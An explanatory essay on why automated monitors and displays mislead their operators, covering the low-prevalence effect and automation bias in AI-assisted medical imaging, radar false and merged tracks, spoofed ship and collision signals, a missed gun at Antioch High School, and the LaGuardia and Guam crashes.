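According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found the effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners as well as students in the laboratory, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Many attempts to reduce the effect have failed.

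Real targets are usually rarer than the 1% in the experiment. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* puts the rate at three to five cancers per 1,000 breast-screening cases. *The message matters* cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20–40% of cancers. It also cites a study of expert readers in a clinic, which identified the rarity of cancers as one cause of the misses.

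Someone who almost never finds a target may stop searching sooner, or may want stronger evidence before reporting one. Both changes push an operator towards answering "nothing there". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse the second change, which psychologists call a criterion shift, in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Readers seem to do something similar when a prompt is missing.

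Marks on an image can shorten the search further. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* links early quitting to task-relevant cues. It also summarises experiments by Kunar, Drew and their colleagues in which people relied too heavily on computer marks, especially when the marks appeared with the image. In such a search, a mark in one place can cause the observer to miss a target elsewhere, so even a correct alert may lead to an omission error.

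### Why a good monitor can make checking worse

A better monitor leaves fewer misses for the operator to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a radiologist reads 10,000 mammograms a year, 40 of them with cancer, and software marks 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy scans. One in 250 of all the scans shows cancer, but only four of the 8,968 unmarked scans do, or about one in 2,240. If the software improves and marks 99% of cancers, the radiologist will encounter an unmarked one about every two and a half years.

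The low-prevalence effect should be worse among these unmarked scans than among mammograms as a whole, but Wolfe's results are not enough to estimate how much worse. An experiment with one target in 22,000 images would need 220,000 images to include ten targets.

The radiologist also has good reason to trust the software more. *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating AI in clinics, calls reliance on the absence of an alert "AI omission trust" and argues that it becomes more dangerous as a system's good record leads people to trust it. This is a theory, not an experimental finding, but it fits what the mammogram readers did with software they knew to be sensitive.

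A better monitor can still reduce the total number of missed events, however, even if operators check it less well. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of events, and an operator confirms every correct alert and finds 60% of the events the monitor misses. Together they miss 8% of events. With a monitor that detects 95%, they would miss only 4%, even if the same operator found only 20% of the events it missed.

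The danger is greater when the monitor is good on average but poor at one kind of case. Alberdi and colleagues warn that an aid could reduce the risk for the average patient while increasing it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. Operators form their habits across all cases, and those habits are least suited to the cases where the monitor is weakest. The same applies if a good monitor suddenly gets worse, for example after a faulty update.

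### Do newer AI systems have the same effect?

The mammography software in these experiments is more than twenty years old. A modern system that makes fewer mistakes might affect people differently, so experiments published since the start of 2025 are relevant.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, a study of pathologists, comes closest to testing omission errors. It reports carcinomas that pathologists missed because of AI assistance, and concludes that this assistance can cause clinically important errors if people use it without caution. It describes young pathologists as the most vulnerable. This supports the older finding that people using an aid can miss cancers they would have caught alone.

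*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how people's readings of X-rays changed after they saw an AI's verdict. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Students' accuracy also fell by 3.4 points on X-rays that showed disease or injury, counting the AI's right and wrong verdicts together. This suggests that the AI led students to miss things, but the figures for wrong verdicts do not separate misses from false alarms.

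Other experiments test wrong advice, which is easier to study than missing alerts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

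Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Without AI, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm in the same cases, they called only seven unremarkable. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. With only nine readers in the experiment, the contrast with Dratsch's experts may be chance. But a false mark also gives an expert something definite to examine and reject, which a missing mark does not, so experts who resist false alarms may still make omission errors. In the older mammography trial, the best readers seemed to lose the most.

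*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a recent study, provides contrary evidence. Second readers saw a first reader's opinion, which came from either an AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI, so the second readers evidently did not defer to the AI more than to a colleague. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, so many of its wrong opinions were probably unnecessary recalls rather than missed cancers. The final decisions were also less accurate overall with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%.

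The newer experiments confirm that wrong output from an AI can lead people towards wrong answers, particularly people with little experience. They provide much less evidence about what happens when the AI flags nothing. They also don't settle this question for baggage screening. Experiments on rare targets show that screeners miss a larger share of threats when threats are scarce, but not how the absence of an AI alert affects those misses.

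### An imperfect monitor can still be worth having

The X-ray experiment shows why an aid can mislead people and still help them on balance. If accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, whatever the mix of cases, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points when it was right, the threshold would be about 42%. Any AI a hospital would consider buying should be right far more often than that. The calculation treats all errors alike, though a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary recall.

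Large trials in breast screening are also encouraging. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites trials such as MASAI, a Swedish study of AI-supported mammogram reading, as evidence that AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44% in some kinds of screening without a meaningful loss of detection. In another trial, described in the double-reading study, Dembrower and colleagues replaced one of two radiologists with an AI. Detection stayed about the same, at 1.02 times the previous rate, but disagreements that needed a further decision rose by 38%.

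These trials measure how many cancers radiologists and software find together. A hospital deciding whether to use the software needs that total, but it does not show how many of the software's misses the radiologists caught. A trial could succeed because the software finds many cancers that radiologists overlook, even if radiologists rarely find the ones the software misses.

Spending little time on silent cases can also be a sensible choice. In the earlier camera example, watching the unflagged clips would reveal at most one event every 278 hours, so almost any other use of that time would do more good. Wickens and Dixon, as summarised in the review by Alberdi and colleagues, think many operators know their aid is imperfect but depend on it anyway to save their attention for other tasks. Moray, also cited there, objects to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator for what is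 often a fault in the tool.

Searching less hard when the monitor gives no alert is less sensible if others believe the operator is still searching those cases thoroughly. An airport or hospital may then accept a less sensitive monitor because it expects people to find what the monitor misses, even though those people have reasonably stopped looking so hard.

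## Why does a display show objects that are not there?

Checking an alert against the display works only if the display is right. A false object is one that appears on the display but does not exist, or that is shown in the wrong place or as the wrong thing. It may come from a stray echo, a fault in the tracker or a signal that somebody sent on purpose. It usually looks like any other object on the screen, so recognizing it as false requires independent evidence.

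### How many detections make an object?

A tracker starts a new track after a few consistent plots, as the former air traffic controller Ceca Bunjevac explains in *Surveillance Data Processing Trade-offs*. One simple rule is to require a detection in at least two of three successive scans.

Suppose that on each scan a radar has a 0.8 chance of detecting a real object and a 0.05 chance of making a false detection in any one patch of empty sky. Both numbers are invented, and the second is high. If *p* is the chance of a detection per scan, the chance of detections on at least two of three scans is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, and the chance of detections on all three is *p*³.

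| Detections required | Real objects that get a track | Empty patches that get a false track |
|---|---|---|
| One in three scans | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Two in three scans | 89.6% | 0.725% |
| Three in three scans | 51.2% | 0.0125% |

Requiring three detections instead of two cuts false tracks by a factor of 58, but leaves almost half of real objects without a track after three scans.

The tracker can still pick up those objects on later scans, so the stricter rule mostly delays their tracks. If the tracker keeps applying its rule to the latest three scans, a real object gets a track after 2.6 scans on average when the rule requires two detections and after 4.8 when it requires three. For a radar that updates every 5 to 12 seconds, the difference is 11 to 27 seconds. Later scans also create more chances for false tracks in empty patches. With a scan every five seconds, a single patch would produce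 a false track about every 19 minutes under the two-detection rule and about every 12 hours under the three-detection rule.

This arithmetic assumes that scans are independent, meaning that a detection on one scan doesn't change the chance of a detection on the next. Random noise roughly fits this assumption. The Venice radar, at its permitted limit, would produce four false detections a second. If the tracker searches 25 cells around each one, the chance of another random detection there in the next two scans is about 1 in 20,000. A two-in-three rule would then let through one false track about every 80 minutes.

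However, many false detections are not random. If a building produces a false detection in the same place on 80% of scans, the two-in-three rule will give it a track 89.6% of the time, as it would a real aircraft detected equally often, because the rule tests only whether detections persist.

### Clutter and reflected signals

Clutter is the unwanted echo from things such as grass, buildings, rain and waves. When it passes the threshold, the display shows a symbol with no call sign, which may stay still or jump about. A controller can recognise clutter in the raw data if the echo is a ragged patch that blends into its surroundings. The lack of a transponder reply is weaker evidence, because a real vehicle may have no transponder. In clear weather, a controller in a tower can look outside to check whether anything is there.

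A reflection can be more convincing because it may come with a real aircraft's code. Air traffic controllers use secondary radar alongside ordinary echoes. It transmits a radio signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The radar works out the aircraft's direction from where the antenna is pointing, and its distance from how long the reply takes to arrive. If the antenna points at a large building, the signal can bounce off it to an aircraft elsewhere, and the reply can return by the same route. The display then shows a second aircraft in the direction of the building, farther away than the real one because the signal took a longer path.

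Cameron (1974), in *Further Studies of ATCRBS Based on ARTS-III Derived Data*, examined 100 scans from the airport radar at Milwaukee, which had a serious problem with false targets. Most of the false targets came from two reflecting surfaces close to the radar, and the real aircraft that produced them were mostly between 8 and 48 nautical miles away. The radar had a feature meant to stop transponders from replying to reflected interrogation signals. Cameron calculated that it should have prevented a major fraction of the false targets, but it seemed not to be working. Anyone who looked briefly at the site's obstruction chart could have predicted the problem.

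Airports had sent Cameron most of these recordings because they had problems, so Milwaukee was worse than a typical site. But reflections still occur, and Bunjevac gives the sea around Malta and snow-covered ground in Switzerland as modern sources.

A controller can check for a reflection by looking for another aircraft with the same code. This was less conclusive in 1973, when eight of the 21 aircraft that Cameron lists at Milwaukee used the code 1100 at some point. A primary radar is a better check because it detects echoes and needs no reply, so it should show nothing at the false position. Bunjevac suggests mapping the areas prone to reflections and stopping the tracker from starting tracks there, but a real aircraft first detected in such an area would not get a track either.

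Transponders also reply to signals from other radars. A reply to another radar arrives after an arbitrary delay, so the distance calculated from it is arbitrary too. The distance will probably be different on the next scan, so the rule for starting tracks should remove most of these false detections.

### One aircraft, two tracks

A tracker looks for an aircraft's next plot within a window. Bunjevac explains that a window that is too large may also contain another aircraft's plot, while one that is too small can exclude the real update. When the update is excluded, the tracker may continue the old track using predictions and start a new one from the unmatched plot, so one aircraft appears as two.

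Kuffner, Yenson and Johnson (2012), in *U.S. Department of Transportation Federal Aviation Administration Field Demonstration #2*, describe several such faults at Dallas/Fort Worth. Controllers followed live traffic on a prototype display for seven days while colleagues in another tower directed the traffic. Some targets flashed on and off, some split, and some appeared repeatedly, which the researchers called "caterpillaring". The surveillance system failed a criterion that allowed at most one false track in 2,400 hours of data. A week was too short to test that criterion properly, because even with no false tracks it would have shown little about the next 2,400 hours.

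A controller with a clear view can detect a split track by looking out of the window and counting aircraft. Far from an airport, the controller can't do this, and the usual sign of a split track is two symbols with the same call sign, height and speed.

Two sensors can also produce two tracks when they report different positions for the same aircraft. If a radar's bearings are off by half a degree, it will show an aircraft 100 nautical miles away almost a nautical mile to one side of its true position. Positions can also differ because they were measured at different times. In ADS-B, an aircraft broadcasts its own position about once a second, while radar updates may be 12 seconds apart. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 1.6 nautical miles in 12 seconds, so software that compares an old radar position with a new broadcast may treat the two positions as separate aircraft.

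### A conflict alert for an aircraft and its shadow

A conflict alert warns controllers that two aircraft are too close or soon will be. If one aircraft has two tracks, the software may treat them as two aircraft at the same height with almost no distance between them and raise an alert.

In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, a Cranfield University study, Diack, Blundell and Li found that this was the main source of conflict alerts in an area of West African upper airspace. The system there combined radar with ADS-B and logged 315 alerts between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers judged each alert by checking how many aircraft were involved and how far apart they were.

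| What the reviewers found | Alerts |
|---|---|
| One aircraft with two tracks | 229 |
| No aircraft at the position of either track | 29 |
| Two aircraft with enough separation | 55 |
| Two aircraft that met the criteria for an alert | 2 |

The reviewers therefore judged 313 of the 315 alerts (99.4%) false. The paper gives 99.9% in its summary and 99.99% in its results, but neither matches its counts. The percentage is a share of the alerts that the system issued, so it does not measure how many real conflicts raised no alert.

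The researchers blame poor alignment between the radar and ADS-B signals for the 258 alerts that involved one aircraft or none. In the results they attribute the other 55 to the system's configuration, but in the discussion they blame controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record just before it left the airspace. In one of their examples, two aircraft set off an alert after a controller had done this, even though their 1,000 feet of vertical separation was enough. The reviewers relied on positions and heights from the system's own log, so a wrong position there could have misled them about how far apart two aircraft were.

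In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said false alerts increased their workload and 10 said these alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. Nineteen said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while seven said they simply suppressed the alerts because there were so many. The researchers relied on the controllers' own reports and did not measure workload or awareness directly.

On average, though, the system raised fewer than one alert a day across the whole airspace. Controllers may have felt there were too many because the alerts were almost always wrong, or because they tended to come when traffic was heavy. The system raised a valid alert about once every five or six months, and a controller who suppressed every alert would have suppressed the valid ones too.

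A controller can easily dismiss an alert caused by an aircraft's duplicate track if the display shows which sensor produced each track. In one example, the display showed the radar track in black and the ADS-B track in green, with two labels for the same aircraft as it descended through 14,700 feet. The controller could recognise the fault but still had to stop to look at it.

### Positions that are out of date

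A radar sometimes fails to detect an aircraft it has been tracking. According to Bunjevac, the tracker then uses the predicted position and lowers its estimate of the track's quality. It cancels the track only when the track meets set criteria. Until then, the display shows a smoothly moving symbol even though the radar has made no new detection.

Predictions go wrong quickly at the speed of an airliner. An aircraft at 480 knots covers two nautical miles in 15 seconds, or three missed updates on a five-second radar. If it turned through a right angle just after the last detection, its symbol could be almost three miles from its true position. (The turn would really take some time, so the gap would be smaller.)

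Even with fresh detections, a track can lag behind a turning aircraft. Bunjevac describes an alert between two aircraft after one has already turned away, because the display still shows that aircraft on its old path. She considers a slow response to military turns normal where all traffic is civil, but a possible problem where civil and military aircraft share the airspace.

Other information can go stale in the same way. At Dallas/Fort Worth, Kuffner and colleagues found that the airport's surveillance system occasionally reported an altitude of zero for aircraft that were obviously in the air. The prototype's software kept the zero until it received a different value, so the error from a single bad report could persist.

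To check a suspicious track, a controller can look for a recent plot under the symbol or ask the pilot for the aircraft's heading and height. A display that marked predicted positions would show the controller which tracks to check. Radars also lose real aircraft for a few scans, so a missing plot does not prove that the aircraft has gone. If the tracker cancelled every track at the first missed detection, real aircraft would keep disappearing from the screen.

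### A real aircraft with a false identity

A track can have the right position, speed and height and still be a false object if the display misidentifies it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

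The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for them. The object was the Tornado, which had just begun its descent. The Patriot computer classified missiles partly by how they flew, using criteria that covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

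The crew did check the track by interrogating it with IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded question to an aircraft's transponder. They received no reply. But the computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the characteristics for identifying a hostile missile, so the check repeated part of the evidence behind the label.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, most likely in its power supply. The missile battery could send encrypted IFF queries but did not have the codes for a simpler type that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the aircraft's whole IFF unit had lost power, it could not have replied to either type of query, so it is uncertain how much the codes would have helped.

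The Tornado was following the published speed and height for its return, and a crew with a wider picture of the air traffic would have been more likely to recognise it as friendly. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

Waiting would also have been a check, because the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had about a minute to decide, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been correct. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had little training in recognising false alarms.

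Ships sometimes use false identities deliberately. According to Malaysiakini's *MMEA* (2026), the Norwegian broadcaster NRK found tankers using the identities of 17 ships that had been scrapped long before. One sanctioned tanker, the Tirex, had reportedly passed an inspection in Malaysia under the name Pepperoni, with the registration number of a scrapped Norwegian ship. The Malaysian coastguard disputed this, saying that Tirex and Pepperoni were two different tankers of almost the same size and that a physical check in July 2026 had found them 11 km apart. Radio signals alone would have been poor evidence, since the ships' names and numbers were in doubt.

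### False collision warnings over Washington

Radio interference can make a display show an aircraft where none exists. On the morning of 1 March 2025, pilots approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received warnings of nearby aircraft that were not there. The warnings came from TCAS, an onboard system that sends radio queries to the transponders of other aircraft and can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the false warnings affected at least a dozen flights between 6 and 10 a.m., and quoted one pilot as saying, "We had to dive a little bit".

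Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) gave further details in a letter citing a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefing. They wrote that in the first week of March there were ten false resolution advisories, and three aircraft abandoned their approaches. The FAA had analysed the radio spectrum and traced the cause to a Secret Service counter-drone system, which operators had used outside the limits agreed with the FAA.

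Accounts differ over who was responsible. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the Navy had tested counter-drone technology with the Secret Service on the same frequency band as TCAS, despite an earlier FAA warning. The acting head of the FAA confirmed his account, according to FlightGlobal. But Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied taking part. The evidence that counter-drone equipment caused the warnings is therefore stronger than the evidence about who operated it.

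A pilot has only seconds to respond to a resolution advisory, which leaves little opportunity to check it. These advisories came a month after a collision near the same airport had killed 67 people. Looking outside might not help, because a pilot can fail to see an aircraft that is there.

The controller's display can serve as a check on TCAS, but it may not be fully independent. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), TCAS, secondary radar and ADS-B all use the same two radio frequencies and have no way to prove that a message is genuine. Interference that affects TCAS could in principle affect the other two as well. Primary radar is a better check because it relies on echoes rather than these messages.

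### Ships that sail in straight lines

Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and ship-tracking websites draw their maps from these broadcasts. Interference can cause a ship's satellite navigation receiver to give the wrong position, which the ship then broadcasts without its crew intending to. Somebody can also broadcast a false message, possibly for a ship that does not exist.

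Interference produced many false positions during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The shipping journalist Mike Schuler (2026) reported in *Electronic Fog of War* on 10 March that ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz when they were stationary or moving elsewhere. The tracking company MarineTraffic exposed the error by replaying the tracks and comparing them with the headings the ships reported. Maritime authorities had counted more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in the area in 24 hours.

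Some false positions are obvious from the map. Two months later, Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate* described about 120 ships shown in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently travelling at nearly 50 knots while staying in the same place.

Software can catch such impossible speeds. UKMTO (2025), a British naval service that warns merchant ships of danger, treats a speed above 25 knots as a possible sign of false data for a commercial vessel of more than 1,000 gross tonnes. But this test would not catch a ship with a false position at sea and a believable speed of 12 knots.

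The supposed Iranian tanker Khat Shekan was a more believable false object. In November 2026 some tracking sites showed it apparently carrying oil for China, and it seemed to have sailed past an American naval blockade. According to Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), analysts thought its position was very probably fake and that the ship might not exist. It had no permanent registration number or record of earlier voyages, and several other tracking services did not show it.

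Those gaps made the ship look suspicious but did not prove that the sea was empty. MarineTraffic also checked satellite images. According to its statement in Proto Thema's *Μυστήριο με το ιρανικό τάνκερ που δήθεν έσπασε τον αμερικανικό αποκλεισμό* (2026), the latest available image showed no matching vessel at the reported location. Such an image is strong evidence because it does not depend on the ship's broadcasts. It still has to show the right place at the right time, since a real tanker could have moved on before the satellite passed.

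A display can also show the crew's own ship in the wrong place. In May 2022, the 225-metre bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of a reef in Australia's Great Barrier Reef. gCaptain, citing the Australian accident investigators, reports that one of the ship's three GPS units had begun to give false positions, probably because of a faulty antenna. The electronic chart, the radars and the AIS all showed the same wrong position, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault, but comparing the three GPS units could have. Where interference might affect all the receivers at once, the crew need a check that doesn't use satellites. UKMTO advises ships in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz to check their position by non-electronic methods.

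## Why does a display leave out objects that are there?

A real object in the area the monitor covers is omitted if the display does not show it separately. The operator sees either empty space in its place or a symbol that also stands for something else.

A display may leave out an object for five main reasons. The object may be out of the sensor's range, hidden behind something or too small to detect. It may be so close to other objects that the processor merges them into one. The tracker may discard a real detection as too weak or irregular. A rule may suppress the alert about an object that the monitor has tracked correctly. Finally, the monitor may stop working without any sign of a fault.

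When an alert is suppressed or a monitor has stopped working, the object may still be on the screen, with only the warning missing. For an operator who depends on alerts, the effect is much the same as if the object had been left off the display. But the cause determines where someone could find the missing object.

### A gun the cameras may not have seen

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. The school's cameras were connected to Omnilert, the gun-detection software that reacted to a bag of crisps at Kenwood later that year. The software did not detect his gun, as GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025) reported.

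Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told NBC News that the gun was not visible because of where it and the shooter were. According to Futurism, he added that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system". The school district's spokesperson gave a slightly different reason, saying that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read and to activate that alarm", according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*.

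The software can miss a gun because no camera can see it or because it is too far away. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide. At 5 metres, the image covers a strip 10 metres wide, and a 20-centimetre handgun held side-on spans about 38 pixels. At 20 metres it spans about ten, and at 40 metres about five. A distant gun appears in the video, but in so little detail that the software may give it a low score. Somebody replaying the video might still recognise it from the way the person is holding it. If Fraser is right, a replay would show no gun at all. Both explanations come from organisations with an interest in the answer.

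On 1 May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student whose arm was grazed by a bullet, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. He cites advertising that promised detection "before a shot is fired". He also alleges that Omnilert knew, or should have known, that camera placement, distance, angle, lighting or visibility could make the system fail, according to NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*. So even if the gun was out of sight, Henin would still dispute what the company had led customers to expect.

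The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a miss. A company can measure its software on guns that are visible to a camera, but a school needs to know about all guns. In another invented example, suppose cameras had a usable view of 60% of the guns people drew in a school, and the software detected 95% of those. The system would detect only 57% of all the guns drawn, and better software could raise that figure to 60% at most.

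Sensor coverage can also change from hour to hour. Heavy rain, for example, cuts the area that the Venice airport radar covers to about a sixth. Unless the display marks the smaller range, the ground beyond it looks empty.

### Seven vehicles and two symbols at LaGuardia

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet from Montreal hit a fire truck while landing on runway 4 at LaGuardia. Both pilots died and 39 people went to hospital. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the fullest account in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, whose findings may still change. In August, CNN reporters writing in KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash* did not expect a final report for about six months. The investigation was still going on in October, according to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*.

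The truck was responding to another emergency, on an airliner that had twice abandoned its take-off. Four fire trucks, a tool truck, a truck with boarding stairs and a police vehicle gathered on taxiway D to cross runway 4. None of the seven had a transponder. According to the FAA, controllers see a vehicle without one only as a blue diamond with no identifying information.

The tool truck called the tower at 23:35:47, when the jet was 3.7 nautical miles from the crossing and more than a minute and a half away, but another transmission on the same frequency drowned out the call. The tool truck tried again 34 seconds later. Before the tower replied, the truck's crew arranged for one of the fire trucks, call sign Truck 1, to make the call instead, and Truck 1 moved to the front of the group. The blocked call delayed the exchange by over a minute, and the controller answered Truck 1 after 23:36:56,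 when the jet was about a mile out.

The controller then gave the clearance that put the truck in the jet's path.

| Time | Truck 1 | Landing jet |
|---|---|---|
| 23:37:04 | Receives clearance to cross the runway | About 130 ft above the ground and 4,400 ft from the crossing |
| 23:37:07 | Reads back the clearance and starts moving | 3,700 ft from the crossing |
| 23:37:11 | About 410 ft from the runway edge, at 12 mph | Crosses the start of the runway |
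| 23:37:12 | Controller instructs another aircraft, then tells Truck 1 to stop; it keeps speeding up | 30 ft up and 2,550 ft from the crossing |
| 23:37:17 | Past the line where vehicles must hold, at 24 mph | Main wheels touch down 1,450 ft from the crossing |
| 23:37:20 | Just over 100 ft from the runway, at 29 mph; controller again says stop | Starts braking |
| 23:37:22 | Enters the runway at 30 mph | 400 ft from the crossing, at 106 knots |
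| About 23:37:24 | Turns left just before the collision | Last recorded speed 90 knots |

The tower's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar with transponder signals and other data, and is meant to warn controllers when it predicts a conflict on a runway. It gave no visual or audible warning. It showed only two radar targets for the seven vehicles, both on the taxiway near where the group had gathered. A replay of the system's data showed neither target crossing onto the runway where the jet landed, according to AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026).

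### How vehicles merge

The FAA concluded that the system could not form a high-confidence track because the vehicles were so close together that their radar targets kept merging and separating.

Suppose five trucks stand in a line, 15 metres apart from centre to centre, and their echoes run together. The processor records one large plot, centred on the middle truck. When the front truck drives off and its echo separates, the centre of the remaining plot shifts back 7.5 metres, although no truck has reversed. On a radar that sweeps once a second, that jump looks like a vehicle backing up at 27 km/h. The truck that is actually moving appears as a new plot with no history. If it pulls up beside another vehicle, the two plots merge and the tracker has to start over.

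This was roughly what happened on taxiway D, where the vehicles were bunched together at varying distances and Truck 1 moved to the front shortly before it crossed. If the vehicles had carried transponders, the system could have told them apart by identity as well as by echo.

Merging explains the confusion while the vehicles were standing together, but it explains less clearly what happened afterwards. By 23:37:20, Truck 1 had driven about 350 feet from its waiting position. Its echo should have been separate by then, unless other vehicles followed closely for most of that distance. The preliminary findings do not explain why the display still showed nothing approaching the runway. The radar may have missed the truck on some sweeps, or the tracker may have received good detections but too few to confirm a new track.

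### Detections that the tracker rejects

Every tracker ignores some real detections, because the rules that keep out false tracks also delay real ones. The delay is longest for objects that the radar detects only now and then, as happened with the LaGuardia vehicles. Under the two-in-three rule, an object that the radar detects 30% of the time has a 22% chance of getting a track from any three scans, compared with 90% for one detected 80% of the time.

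The tracker is also likely to lose such an object again soon. Suppose it cancels a track after three missed scans in a row. Over any three scans, the chance of three misses is 0.8% for the object detected 80% of the time and 34% for the one detected 30% of the time. The weaker object flickers on and off the display, and an operator might reasonably take it for clutter.

The standard for displaying a target may also be lower than the standard for using it in an alert. At LaGuardia, two targets were good enough to show, but the system had no vehicle track reliable enough to compare with the jet's. So a controller can see a symbol for an object and still get no warning about it. The symbol suggests that the system is monitoring the object, even when the alert rule is not using it.

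### The red lights and the truck's real path

ASDE-X could not track the truck, but it did track the jet, which was enough to turn on the red runway entrance lights that warn drivers on a taxiway of traffic approaching on the runway. Airport video confirmed that the lights came on. They turned red at 23:36:51, thirteen seconds before the controller cleared Truck 1 to cross, and went out about three seconds before the collision. They are designed to go out two to three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing. The truck therefore drove towards the runway while the lights were red. The NTSB has not yet said whether the crew noticed them or why they continued.

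Investigators had no usable ASDE-X track of the truck, so they used preliminary vehicle tracking data, airport surveillance video, radio and cockpit recordings, and the jet's flight data recorder to establish its movements. They also kept the truck's own data recorder, its engine control module and a tablet from its cab for later examination. The tablet could show the truck's position and warn its crew that they were approaching a runway, but it could not predict a collision. There are no recordings of the radio messages that the emergency vehicles sent to each other. The driver of the tool truck says she saw the jet and called "stop stop stop" on the radio.

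### Would an alert have prevented the collision?

The controller already knew that emergency vehicles were waiting, having just spoken to one of them, so the missing symbols do not explain the decision to clear the truck. The danger came from the jet, which ASDE-X was tracking and which the same controller had cleared to land two minutes earlier.

The omission removed a second chance to catch the mistake, though that chance would have been short. The truck started moving at 23:37:07, and the controller told it to stop five to eight seconds later, depending on whether one uses the preliminary report's timeline or the cockpit recording times that AIN gives. An alert based on the truck's movement could hardly have gained more time than that, and probably would have gained less, since the system would have needed a few sweeps to detect the movement. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB chair, said investigators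 needed to do more work to determine whether an alert could have prevented the crash, according to AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck* (2026).

An alert in the tower would also have had to reach the truck by radio. The firefighter operating the truck's water turret heard "stop stop stop" on the tower frequency but did not know who it was for until he heard the truck's call sign. He then noticed that they had entered the runway. A few seconds might still have mattered, because at 23:37:12 the truck was about 400 feet from the runway and moving slowly enough to stop easily.

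The controller in charge of the runway was giving instructions on both the runway and taxiway frequencies because the only other controller on duty was coordinating the response to the other emergency. Delays had more than doubled the scheduled traffic after 10 p.m., and a dozen flights had landed since 11 p.m. Homendy warned against blaming the controllers for being distracted in such a demanding environment.

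The staffing is in dispute. The FAA found that two other controllers had left an hour early that night, according to ABC7 New York's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). ABC7 also says that after a crash at the airport in 1997, controllers were under orders not to combine positions before midnight. But Homendy described two controllers on the midnight shift as standard procedure at LaGuardia. More staff might have prevented the clearance, while better tracking could have helped only after it was given.

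### A warning that the FAA had switched off

The FAA had deliberately disabled a warning at Guam that could have helped prevent a crash. On the rainy night of 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 descended too early on its approach to the airport and hit a hill about three miles short of the runway, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB published its findings in 2000 in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801*.

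Controllers at Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which compares an aircraft's reported height with the terrain and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low. The system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, but it had produced so many nuisance warnings that the FAA had inhibited it within 54 nautical miles of the radar. It could therefore give warnings only in a ring one nautical mile wide, which lay over the ocean and made up less than 4% of the covered area.

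Investigators found that without the inhibition, the system would have alerted the controller 64 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for a warning to reach the pilots and for them to climb. This is a much stronger case than LaGuardia, where an alert might have gained a few seconds.

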